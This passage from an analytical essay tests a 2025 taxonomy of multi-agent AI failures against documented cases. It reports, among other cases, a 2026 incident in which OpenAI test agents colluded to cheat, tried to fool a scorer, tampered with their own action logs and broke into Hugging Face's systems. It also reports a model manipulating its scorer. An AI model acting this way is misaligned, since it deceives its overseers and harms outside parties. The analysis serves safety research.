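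The crash also provides some evidence that brief pauses can help. An automatic safeguard halted trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Markets now use these circuit breakers widely, and Hammond and colleagues suggest similar pauses for other groups of adaptive agents. However, we can't tell from one recovery what would have happened without the pause. A pause also works only if someone runs the place where the agents meet and can stop them all at once.

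### Cycles, phase transitions and chaos

Learning agents can also fail to converge. Suppose thousands of navigation apps choose each morning between two identical roads, and 60% of cars took the first road yesterday. Each app multiplies its odds of choosing the first road by e^(−a(0.6 − 0.5)), where *a* is the strength of its reaction. It repeats this update every day with the new share. An even split is the equilibrium for any value of *a*.

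| Day | Cars on first road, *a* = 7 | Cars on first road, *a* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 43% | 38% |
| 2 | 55% | 64% |
| 3 | 46% | 33% |
| 4 | 53% | 69% |
| 5 | 48% | 28% |
| Long run | 50% | 22% and 78% on alternate days |

When *a* is below 8, each overshoot is smaller than the last, but when it is above 8, each is larger, until the traffic swings from one road to the other every day. This is a phase transition, an abrupt shift in a system's behaviour after a small change in its settings. An engineer who tested the apps at 7 would have no warning that an update to 9 would cause these swings.

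Chotibut and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with this kind of learning, a strong enough reaction can make daily traffic chaotic if the roads differ in capacity. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, even though nothing in the system is random. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that chaos becomes typical as the number of learning agents grows. But they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems, and the theory mostly concerns small, abstract games with simple learners.

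The methods that work best for a single agent lose their guarantees in a group. A lone Q-learner will find the best strategy under modest conditions, but several learning together may cycle forever. The Q-learners in the pricing experiments usually settled, though nothing guaranteed that they would. Cycles can be harmless, but they can also break a system that relies on agents settling. For example, some online auctions are designed so that bidders do best by bidding what an item is worth to them, but Hammond and colleagues cite work showing that automated bidders in such auctions may never settle on their true values.

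Researchers have begun to look for learning rules that prevent this. The penalty kick described earlier shows the idea. Let *x* be how far the kicker leans towards shooting left and *y* how far the goalkeeper leans towards diving left, both between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning even odds. The kicker's average payoff is −*xy* and the keeper's is *xy*. If both adjust at the same moment in small steps of 0.1, *x* becomes *x* − 0.1*y* and *y* becomes *y* + 0.1*x*. The square of their distance from the equilibrium at even odds, *x*² + *y*², then grows by 1% with every step, so the players spiral outwards. If they take turns to adjust instead, with the kicker going first, *x*² + *y*² − 0.1*xy* is the same after every round, so they circle the equilibrium without drifting away from it.

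Hammond and colleagues cite studies that build such fixed quantities into multi-agent learning to make it more predictable. They also suggest limiting the size and frequency of updates (in the traffic example, keeping *a* below 8) or staggering the agents' updates. Nobody has shown that these methods work for large language models, whose behaviour does not reduce to one or two numbers.

### Collective agency

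Besides instability, some writers worry that a group of AI systems could itself become something like an agent, much as a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues call this emergent agency, and treat a group's capabilities and its goals separately.

Long-term planning can be an emergent capability. Some learning systems combine an "actor", which picks actions, with a "critic", which only scores them. The actor may choose actions based only on the next score, yet together the two can learn to plan far ahead. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this from accumulation, where several systems each contribute a piece of a task. Accumulation can also be dangerous, because models that each pass a safety test may together do something the test was meant to rule out.

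It is harder to tell when a group has a goal. Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In their example, moderation bots on a social network each try only to increase engagement or remove disliked content, but together they steadily shift the users' politics. If assuming a political aim predicted the bots' combined behaviour better than their separate instructions did, it would make sense to say that the group had that aim.

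One way to apply this standard is to block the route to the supposed goal and see whether the group finds another. Termites, for example, will repair a damaged mound. The two Amazon bots reliably raised the price of a textbook, but they did so through a feedback loop, without a goal. If one seller had capped its price, the other bot would not have found another way to push it up.

In 2025 Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that this part of their taxonomy was speculative. They gave no case study because they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, nor of any elsewhere that posed an obvious risk. Their closest example was a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that built structures without central control. The July 2026 Hugging Face incident is now a candidate case study.

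Whether there are other examples depends on the definition. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as any behaviour of a whole system that cannot be deduced from its parts. Its scenario of an electricity grid run by AI agents includes trading agents that copy one another and agents that collude tacitly. These dangers are real, but they are mostly the network effects, feedback loops and collusion already described, so calling them emergent adds little. The term "collective agency" is most useful when kept for groups that persistently pursue a goal. The study is also based on scenarios, so it shows what might happen but does not estimate how often.

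The proposed safeguards are also tentative. Researchers could compare what a group does with what its members do separately, adapt formal methods for detecting goals in single agents, and run dangerous-capability tests on groups. Hammond and colleagues say that existing methods for measuring emergence need a lot of computing power and have not yet proved useful in practice. Some also depend on information about deployed agents that outsiders and rival developers cannot get.

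### More ways in

Security differs from the other three factors because it involves an attacker who wants the system to fail. The attacker needs only one weak point, and a group of agents has many. Ten agents that all talk to one another have 45 connections, and each connection carries messages that the recipient may trust. If each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of accepting a harmful message, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one accepts it is about 40%. Copies of one model are more likely to all accept it or all reject it.

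Harmful content can spread in the same way as an honest mistake. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which it spread through ordinary exchanges between up to a million agents, and the number of steps needed to reach them all grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles each round, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million. In another study they cite, false information persisted in document stores that agents consulted later, so removing the first affected agent might not have stopped the spread.

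Agents that watch over other agents can also become targets. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on invented documents that mentioned a weakness of language models, then asked it to write film reviews for a high score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in about 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, and never when told that it was a person. Further training that rewarded high scores from the flawed scorer made the attempts more common. The model is old and its training documents pointed it towards the weakness, so the 4% rate is poor evidence about current systems. The increase under further training is more worrying, because developers often train models on scores from other models.

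How agents are arranged also affects their security. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 arrangements in which a malicious user asks for something harmful. The table gives the share of harmful tasks completed by a single GPT-4o agent and by six team designs built on the same model.

| Setting | Single agent | Safest team | Least safe team |
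|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 10.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |
| Writing code | 9.4% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Desktop computer | 4.5% | 2.3% | 9.1% |

In the coding tasks, every team was less safe than the single agent, while in the browser three of the six teams were safer. The desktop results mean little, because there were only 44 harmful tasks and the agents could hardly do ordinary desktop work either. Overall, Hagag and colleagues found that most multi-agent designs were more vulnerable than a single agent, and none was the safest in every setting. They suspect that dividing the work also divides responsibility for judging it. An agent that sees only a narrow instruction may not be able to tell what the whole task is for.

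Ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference in safety. In the browser, the least safe team completed 95% of harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent. A company that chose its design by performance alone could therefore unknowingly pick the most vulnerable one.

Hammond and colleagues suggest secure protocols for messages between agents, isolation to contain a breach, logs that reveal tampering, permanent identifiers and security tests of whole groups of agents. The results on architecture strongly support group tests but don't cover the other measures. Isolation should work in principle, because fewer connections make it harder for anything to spread. But it also cuts off useful information, and Hagag and colleagues cite work by Peigné and colleagues that calls the resulting loss of collaboration a "multi-agent security tax".

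A company can test its own team of agents before deploying it, but it cannot easily test that team with the agents it will meet in an open market, because those belong to other companies that may not want to share them. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help developers coordinate such tests, for example through AI safety institutes.

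## Sorting real cases

Documented cases are harder to sort than invented examples, whose inventor decides whether the agents' goals overlap and whether people want them to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe thirteen documented cases, and a table in their report shows which failure modes and risk factors each one illustrates.

| Failure mode | Case studies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Cars with two driving codes | 1 |
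| Conflict | Simulated nations; shared resources; manipulation of a financial benchmark; cooperation over generations of language models; automated nuclear deterrence | 5 |
| Collusion | German petrol stations; hidden messages between language models | 2 |
| None | Facts lost in rewriting; harmful content spreading between agents; the 2010 flash crash; safe models combined to get round safeguards; attacks on a scoring model | 5 |

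Five of the 13 cases (38%) have no failure mode. Even this share makes the scheme look better than it is, because the first five case studies appear in the chapter on failure modes and so were bound to have one. Of the eight that illustrate risk factors, only three have a failure mode, and all three are conflicts.

Hammond and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the tally can't show how common each failure is. Only three come from outside the laboratory: the petrol stations, the flash crash and automated deterrence. One counts as collusion, one as conflict and one as neither, and none involved anything like a present-day AI agent.

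### What the unmarked cases share

In four of the five unmarked cases, the agents' goals explain very little. An article loses facts as models rewrite it, whether or not the models share a goal. Harmful content spreads because agents trust the messages they receive. In the flash crash, a selling program followed a fixed rule and fast traders reacted to it. And when someone splits a harmful job between two models that are each safe alone, only that person's goal explains the harm.

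The scoring case fits this pattern less well. The model that wrote film reviews manipulated the scorer to get a high score, but the scorer gained nothing and did not knowingly help. One agent exploited another, and the grid has no cell for an agent that manipulates its scorer.

The flash crash could arguably have been marked as a conflict. Traders have overlapping goals, so the crash would count as one if they missed joint gains. Falling prices alone don't qualify, because a buyer gains what a panicked seller loses. If the panic stopped trades that both sides would have wanted, the crash was also a conflict. It has no mark because the mark was decided by what best explains the crash, although the definition of conflict depends only on the outcome.

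The manipulated benchmark raises the opposite problem. Hammond and colleagues classify the trading agent's deception as conflict. But traders are supposed to compete, and the only failure the grid lists for agents that should compete is collusion, which a lone trader cannot commit. The manipulator may also have gained only what the other traders lost, in which case cooperation would not have produced a joint gain. The case counts as conflict only if we assume that people want traders to cooperate in keeping the benchmark honest, which is sensible but not part of the definition.

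### The Hugging Face break-in

None of the thirteen cases resembles what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records.

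OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents fully isolated from one another. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the specified way, which they did not intend. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents. On 8 July one of them started what became the main unsanctioned message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

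Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way, so they spent days trying to deceive it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the answers would have passed anyway.

On 11 July, while searching for clues about this scorer, they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Most runs ended early on 12 July for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

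About 95% of the agents involved ran on one model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

### Putting the two questions to it

OpenAI wanted each agent to work as if the others were not there. Strictly, that is neither cooperation nor competition, and the grid has no row for it. But the broad definition of collusion is more flexible than the grid, and cooperation was clearly unwanted here, so the case belongs in the lower row.

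The other question is how far the agents' goals overlapped. Each agent had its own task to pass, so their goals were symmetric, like those of two vans that each want to use the bridge. But they had little reason to conflict, because the agents with impossible tasks all needed a general way to fool the scorer, and one agent could use such a trick without making it less useful to the others.

METR also found agents that risked their own tasks to gather information for the group, which suggests something closer to a single shared goal. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its task, and by giving it up can raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. It would lose 0.05 expected passes and the others would gain 1 in total, so the sacrifice makes sense if the agent values everyone's results equally, but not if it values only its own. An agent with no chance of passing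 loses nothing by helping, so its help is much weaker evidence of a shared goal.

Many of the volunteers were in that last position. They had already seen a forbidden answer and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, but it also believed it was disqualified and agreed after others pressed it. Another removed its own experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. So at least some agents still put their own results first.

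On balance this looks like a mixed-motive setting in which most agents leaned strongly towards helping the others. METR noticed no free-riding and saw only a few explicit trades. The label doesn't depend on exactly how much the agents' interests overlapped, since every cell in the lower row is collusion. The remedy does, because leniency for the first to confess works only on self-interested agents.

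The case also fits the ordinary meaning of collusion, which involves secrecy, reasonably well. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in places, though METR found only small tests of such tampering. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. The most complete description would be collusion against OpenAI's test that harmed Hugging Face.

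The agents also interfered with one another's work. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another asked everyone to wait, then found that someone had overwritten shared files anyway. These would be clear cases of miscoordination if the agents were supposed to cooperate. But only the agents wanted the group to succeed, so these were failures only from their point of view.

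### Was the group an agent?

The main argument for calling this collective agency is what the group could do. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so a lone agent can never learn how its own task is scored. The group could learn this because one agent could arrange for information to reach the others after it had finished. METR judges that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone, which makes the group's ability to reach them a good candidate for an emergent capability.

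The evidence for an emergent goal is weaker. Hammond and colleagues apply the idea only to goals that arise when harmless parts combine, but these parts were not harmless. The agent that started the main board was already looking for ways to cheat before it wrote to anyone, and the group's goal was nearly the same as its own.

Two events during the incident resemble the test of blocking a group's route to see whether it finds another. On 6 July, two days before the main board began, OpenAI replaced the server that held messages from an earlier set of agents, and everything on it was lost. New agents were communicating in unsanctioned ways within a day of starting work. They had no link to the earlier group, so the behavior probably came from a tendency in the model that every copy shared. Then, early on 12 July, all eleven of the agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators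 stopped running. Activity fell sharply, so this group, unlike a termite colony, depended heavily on a few members.

On the other hand, hundreds of agents moved between projects as opportunities appeared, and many joined the attack with no clear idea of how it would help them. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after an agent showed that a way in worked. This looks like a rush, which a network effect may describe better than a collective goal.

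METR had more than a thousand very long records, too many for its staff to read themselves, so they relied on AI analysts running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR thinks these analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the group was. It also can't tell how much the coordination helped, because the agents in the incident never found a general way past the scorer during the days it studied.

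### Or just misaligned agents?

OpenAI's own description suggests a different classification. In its summary, the company wrote that the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, and traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the break-in. If this account is complete, the incident falls outside the 2025 scheme.

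Much of this incident could have happened with one AI system. An agent that knowingly takes a forbidden shortcut when its task is impossible is misaligned even if it works alone. Agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but this very rarely stopped them. METR did find one agent that identified the activity as malicious and refused to join. If all 1,200 had responded that way, the message board would not have led to an attack.

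Isolating the agents would probably have prevented it too, since they depended on one another for credentials, methods and labour. Some would still have cheated, and one might have attempted a break-in alone, but hardly on this scale. Misalignment and contact between agents were probably both necessary, and an investigator who picks only one label is likely to miss the other cause.

| Label | What to examine | What would count against it |
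|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Who could reach whom, and what each agent gained by joining | Isolated agents launch similar attacks |
| Collective agency | What the group could do or pursue that no member could | One agent with the group's whole budget does as well |
| Single-agent misalignment | Which training rewarded cheating, and how one agent behaves when its task is impossible | Agents working alone stay within their limits |
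| Security failure | Access rights, isolation and missed warnings | The defences worked as designed and nobody had any warning |

The security row also has support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping their test environments.

The public evidence on collusion is far better than the evidence on its origin because of the scope of METR's assignment. The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations of such incidents to ask both whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training had caused the behaviour. The seven questions METR agreed with OpenAI covered collaboration but not how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases. That might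 explain much of what happened on the board, and it would make selection pressure an important risk factor, but METR could not follow it up.

Researchers could test which label fits by giving the same model the same impossible tasks, with and without a way to communicate, and counting the break-ins. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment, and OpenAI may not be able to either, since it told METR that it had deactivated the model and closed it to research.

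Of the four labels, collusion is the best single choice within the 2025 scheme, with multi-agent security as the main risk factor. Collusion describes what turned many separate attempts at cheating into one large attack, but it doesn't explain why the agents were willing to cheat.

### Crawlers and a folding bike

All of those agents belonged to one company. The outages at small code-hosting sites that Willis and colleagues attribute to AI crawlers involved several companies. Crawlers are programs that copy web pages automatically. Many are too simple to count as full agents, but they serve rival companies that share a resource.

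Before classifying this outage, an investigator should check whether a single crawler could have caused it. Suppose a site can serve 1,000 pages a minute. If one company's crawler requests 1,200, it overloads the site alone, and the case is outside the taxonomy. If five crawlers request 300 each, the total of 1,500 brings the site down, though none of them would have overloaded it alone.

The outage in the second situation is a conflict. The companies' goals overlap, because all of them lose access when the site fails, and the public would like them to share the site. If each crawler had requested 200 pages a minute, every company would have got its data.

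That verdict assumes that the companies lost something. If each crawler had finished copying the site before it went down, the outage hurt only the site's owner and users. Slowing down would have delayed the companies at least a little, so no alternative would have made anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Strictly, that would not be a conflict, even though the damage was the same. The explanation also depends on what the companies knew. If none could see the others' traffic, the lack of information is enough to explain the first outage. If they carried on after the owner complained, their incentives are a better explanation.

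Anthropic's employee market is hard to classify for another reason, because people wanted its buying and selling agents to cooperate enough to make a deal but compete over the price. The same pair of agents therefore belongs in both rows of the grid. The grid also has no cell for the lower price that the weaker model got for the folding bike. Hammond and colleagues do list "agentic inequality", but as an ethical implication of multi-agent systems, not as a failure mode.

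### Would two people agree?

Hammond and colleagues assigned the marks themselves and did not test whether outsiders would assign the same ones. Cemri and colleagues ran such a test on their own list of failures in teams of language models and found good agreement, but that list has different categories. So it is unknown whether independent coders would agree on miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

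The thirteen cases would make a poor test, because each disagreement would weigh so much. Suppose a second coder accepts every mark except two, calling the flash crash a conflict and giving the manipulated benchmark no failure mode. The coders agree on 11 of 13 cases, or 85%. Both have used the labels in the same proportions (1, 5, 2 and 5), so chance alone would produce agreement on

(1² + 5² + 2² + 5²) / 13² = 55/169, or about 33%

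of cases. Cohen's kappa is then (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.77. Two debatable cases are enough to bring it down from a perfect 1, and a third would take it to roughly 0.66.

Coders would probably agree more often if they followed a fixed order. They could first ask whether one agent could have caused the harm alone, then write down whose wishes they are judging by, and only then compare the agents' goals. They should also be able to give more than one label, as Hammond and colleagues do for risk factors. In the Hugging Face case, a coder limited to one label would have to leave out either the collusion or the misalignment.

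A legal scheme might be easier to apply. Campedelli gives unauthorised system intrusion as an example of criminal behaviour by AI agents, and the unsanctioned message board would count as deviant because it departed from what the operator expected. Two coders could probably agree on both labels quickly. But the break-in would get the same label if one agent had done it alone, so the label would give an investigator no reason to ask how 700 agents came to take part.

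## Comparison with other lists of AI hazards

Hammond and colleagues point out that most safety research concerns one system at a time. Researchers already have lists of hazards for single systems, so a new taxonomy is worth adopting only if it does something those lists don't. It should cover failures they leave out, put each failure in one place, suggest what to do about it, and be useful enough that other researchers adopt it in their own work.

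### Lists written for one system

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes five problems that can arise with one AI system and one owner, and illustrates them with a cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase that is in its way (side effects) or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check every room it cleans (scalable oversight). While trying out new ways to clean, it may put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office (robustness to distributional shift).

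In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided the field into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual conditions), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment (making a system pursue what people value) and systemic safety (the wider setting in which people use AI). Cooperative AI is one of several topics under systemic safety. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues sorted possible catastrophes by source: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They considered competition, but mostly between companies or states, according to Hammond and colleagues.

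The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it combines over 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. MIT added one of these subdomains, "multi-agent risks", in the update that took the repository to 65 frameworks, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*.

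The subdomain's description closely resembles the 2025 taxonomy. It mentions conflict and collusion but not miscoordination, and it paraphrases five of the seven risk factors, leaving out destabilising dynamics and emergent agency. The 2025 report was probably one of its sources. The two projects were not wholly separate, since MIT thanks Anka Reuel, who is on the report's title page, for feedback.

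MIT also sorts risks by cause, asking whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. These questions do not distinguish between kinds of multi-agent failure. The flash crash and the German petrol stations would probably both be classified as unintended harm caused by an AI system after deployment.

### Placing four cases

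The table places four of the report's case studies in these lists. Some of the placements are debatable, and most rely on a generous reading of the lists.

| Case | Amodei (2016) | Hendrycks (2021) | Hendrycks (2023) | MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with two driving codes | Distributional shift | Robustness | None | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Overuse of a shared resource | Side effects | Systemic safety | AI races | Multi-agent risks |
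| German petrol stations | None | None | None | Multi-agent risks |
| Safe models combined to get round safeguards | None | Monitoring | Malicious use | Malicious actors |

Distributional shift fairly describes what happened to the cars, because each met a partner unlike any in its training. Even if every car were trained on both codes, each would still have to choose one, and two cars choosing at random would clash half the time.

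Overuse of a shared resource can look like a side effect. In the lake described earlier, an agent that takes an extra unit of fish gains 0.6, while the other four lose 1.6 in total. If its designer subtracted their loss from its reward, the extra unit would be worth −1 to it and it would leave the fish alone. This would work if one company owned all five agents. But if five companies own one each, a company that makes this change gives up 0.6 for every unit its agent leaves in the lake, so none has much reason to go first.

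The petrol stations are harder to classify. Their high prices don't fit well as a side effect on customers, because margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. An engineer who tested the software at one of those stations would have found nothing wrong. The software wasn't hacking its reward either, since its owner wanted it to earn more money and it did. The 2023 heading "AI races" is also a poor fit, because it covers harm from too much competition and these stations seem to have competed too little.

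Single-agent lists assume that whoever controls the system wants to fix the problem. The owner of a cleaning robot, for example, wants it to stop breaking vases. In a conflict, however, each owner may lose by acting alone to fix the problem, and in collusion the owners gain from it. The 2025 taxonomy is most useful in these cases because it shows that the fix must come from somebody else, such as a regulator or a marketplace operator.

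### What rival schemes sort on

The MIT subdomain is broad enough to include most of these cases but does not separate them into types. Several other schemes do, though their criteria differ.

| Scheme | What it sorts on | Main headings |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues (2025) | How far goals overlap, and whether people want cooperation | Miscoordination, conflict, collusion |
| Manheim (2019) | How over-optimisation makes a model depart from its intended behaviour | Unlikely inputs, regime change, measurement errors, inaccurate internal representations |
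| Bisconti and colleagues (2025) | The scale of the interaction | Micro, meso and macro risks |
| Schroeder de Witt (2025) | Threats to security | Secret collusion, cascades, attacks on oversight |
| Darius and colleagues (2025) | Mainly the stage or activity in which a risk arises | Communication, start-up, limit, exit, coalition-building, resource management, complexity |

Over-optimisation means pursuing a measure so hard that it stops tracking the aim behind it. This explains the two Amazon bots fairly well. Charging 27% more than a rival is a sensible rule while a person sets the rival's price, but it fails when a second bot starts to set that price by following the first. Manheim's approach explains the Prisoner's Dilemma less well, because the payoffs there are exactly what each country cares about and both still end up worse off. Hammond and colleagues likewise conclude that over-optimisation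 captures some risk factors but not all.

Bisconti and colleagues sort risks by scale, according to a summary in *Institutional AI*, the governance proposal that shares several authors with their paper. Micro risks arise between a few agents, for example when the meaning of a shared term drifts or two agents develop a hidden code. Meso risks arise in groups, for example when members agree too early on a wrong answer. Macro risks affect the whole system and include miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Three conditions make these failures more likely: dense connections between agents, reasoning that others cannot see, and goals that drift apart.

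This scheme helps an investigator trace a failure as it grows. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent's messages grew into a board of 1,200 agents and then into a break-in. But the same case can fall under more than one level. Two sellers who collude through a hidden code present a micro risk in how they communicate and a macro risk in what they do. Bisconti and colleagues also use "miscoordination" for locally rational policies that together produce a harmful result, which Hammond and colleagues would usually call conflict.

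Christian Schroeder de Witt was a major contributor to the 2025 report, so his security agenda complements it more than it competes with it. According to *Institutional AI*, the study of colluding firms, he argues that securing each agent separately does not address threats that arise from interaction, and that measures against those threats often make coordination harder. This is useful when there is an attacker or agents are evading a monitor, but less so in cases like the overfished lake, where there is no attacker.

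Darius and colleagues name 17 risks, including a rough counterpart to each of the three failure modes: inadequate communication for miscoordination, mismanagement of shared resources for conflict, and tacit collusion for collusion. They put these counterparts in three different categories, so their list lacks the 2025 grid's simple contrast between too little cooperation and too much.

But it covers some harms that the grid misses. In one hypothetical scenario, a welfare office's agent wrongly labels an applicant as high risk, and other agencies' agents adopt the label. The applicant faces extra checks and applies for less help. The system treats the drop in applications as a drop in need, so budgets shrink. The allocation may be on the Pareto frontier, since money withheld from one group can go to another. The scenario extrapolates from real automated systems, including SyRI in the Netherlands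 and Robodebt in Australia.

Darius and colleagues also include exit risks, in which some agents come to distrust the rest and leave. This can destroy the system. Hammond and colleagues cover lack of trust as a cause of missed gains, but have no separate heading for systems that collapse because agents leave.

The 2025 grid has the clearest rule for assigning a case, though its borders are disputed. It is less useful as a guide to methods. Hammond and colleagues list 40 research directions, 12 under the failure modes and 28 under the risk factors. At least six involve monitoring or detection, including detecting collusion and monitoring networks, dynamics and collective agents. One good monitor may therefore contribute to several headings, so the headings are a poor way to divide up the work.

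### Delegation games

Hammond had helped develop a more precise scheme the year before the report. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control problems, which arise between an agent and its principal, from cooperation problems, which arise among agents. Either kind can come from a lack of alignment or a lack of capability.

| | Alignment | Capability |
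|---|---|---|
| Control | Does the agent want what its principal wants? | How well does the agent pursue what it wants? |
| Cooperation | Do the players want the same outcomes? | How well do the agents do together? |

A delegation game has two payoff tables for the same actions, one for the agents and one for their principals. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beach road. A car gets 6 for taking the Autobahn and 2 for the beach road. If both take the same route, each car's payoff falls by 3 on the Autobahn or by 2 on the beach road.

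| | B takes the Autobahn | B takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the Autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| A takes the beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. The same preferences can appear as different numbers, for example if someone multiplies every payoff by ten, so both sets of payoffs must first be put on a common scale. Alignment is then

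1 − ½ × (distance between the two sets of payoffs)

The distance runs from 0 for identical preferences to 2 for opposite ones, so alignment runs from 1 to 0. Suppose car A's passenger values the beach road at 6 and the Autobahn at 2, with the same penalties for congestion. Row by row in the table, the car's payoffs are 3, 6, 2 and 0 and the passenger's are −1, 2, 6 and 4. If we subtract the average from each set, scale both to length 1 and measure the straight-line distance between them, alignment is about 0.16.

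Individual capability is the share of the available payoff that an agent obtains, given what the others do:

(payoff achieved − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

If car B takes the Autobahn, car A gets a payoff of 3 by also taking the Autobahn or 2 by taking the beach road. If car A chooses by coin toss, it gets 2.5 on average, which corresponds to a capability of 0.5. Capability doesn't measure whether the passenger is happy, so a car can be very capable and badly aligned.

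For cooperation, we can look at average payoffs. Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3. It would be 4 if they took different routes, and 6 if each could somehow have its favourite outcome at the same time. Of the shortfall of 3, the cars lose 2 because their goals clash, and no amount of skill can recover that. They lose the other 1 because they fail to work together, and they could recover it by taking turns on the Autobahn.

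This is more informative than the word "conflict", and it also reveals an ambiguity in the 2025 definition. Any cell in the table that is better than 3, 3 for one car is worse for the other. Both cars can do better only by taking turns, which gives each 4 on average. Whether the congested Autobahn counts as a conflict therefore depends on whether the cars can take turns.

The arms race is an example of how perfectly aligned agents can end up with a result that is bad for both. Sourbut and colleagues add that the loss has no upper limit. Suppose two agents get 100 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and its partner gets 0. Each agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so two perfectly aligned and capable agents get 1 each instead of 100. Raising the 100 and the 101 by the same amount makes the loss as large as we like.

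Miscoordination fits this scheme as perfect alignment among the agents combined with poor collective capability. The scheme also makes the Hugging Face incident easier to describe. The agents were poorly aligned with OpenAI but well aligned with one another, and they were collectively capable. An investigator can report all of this without choosing between "collusion" and "misalignment".

Collusion between companies, however, does not count as a failure. If two petrol stations' programs keep prices high, both owners benefit, and the principals' welfare is as high as it can be. Customers are not principals in this game, because Sourbut and colleagues assume that every principal has exactly one agent. Customers with their own buying agents could be included, but those who buy petrol themselves would still be left out.

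### Is only miscoordination a failure?

The January 2026 governance proposal *Institutional AI* also starts from incentives. It reserves the term "proper failure" for miscoordination, in which agents fail to achieve their own objectives, and treats conflict and collusion as the natural result of agents following their incentives. On this view, engineers can address conflict and collusion only by changing the payoffs.

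The proposal models sanctions as a change to the agents' payoffs. If an agent's original payoff is u and the sanction for its action is S, its new payoff is u − S. Let Δu be the most any agent could gain by deviating alone from the best joint outcome. If the sanction S for deviating is larger than Δu, no agent gains by deviating alone.

In the arms race described earlier, a country gains 1 by arming while the other disarms. Suppose an outside body imposes a sanction of 1.5 on arming.

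| A's choice | A's payoff if B disarms | A's payoff if B arms |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm | −1 | −3 |
| Arm, without the sanction | 0 | −2 |
| Arm, with the sanction | −1.5 | −3.5 |

With the sanction, disarming is better for both A and B in both cases. The model works well here, as long as somebody can detect and punish arming.

The formula works less well in the Stag Hunt. A hunter who abandons the stag for a hare sees their payoff drop from 3 to 2, so nobody gains by deviating and the formula requires no sanction. But hunters who don't trust each other may both settle for hares. That is a conflict in the 2025 sense, and a believable promise is enough to resolve it, so some conflicts can be resolved without changing the payoffs.

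The label "proper failure" is also misplaced. Two countries that both arm get −2 each when they could have had −1, so they too fall short of their own objectives. The agents get what they want only in collusion, where someone else loses. It would therefore be better to group conflict with miscoordination and put collusion in a separate category, as the rows of the 2025 grid do.

The formal model has a more serious problem with collusion. It defines the best joint outcome as the one with the highest total payoff for the players. In the quantity-setting market described earlier, each firm earned 1,444 per round under competition and 1,800 under perfect collusion. If the two firms are the only players, the best joint outcome is the cartel, and a sanction designed to protect it would punish whichever firm broke the cartel by producing more. The model is useful for analysing collusion only if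 its players include customers. The companion experiment, *Institutional AI*, avoided this problem by prohibiting collusion directly instead of deriving its rules from the firms' payoffs.

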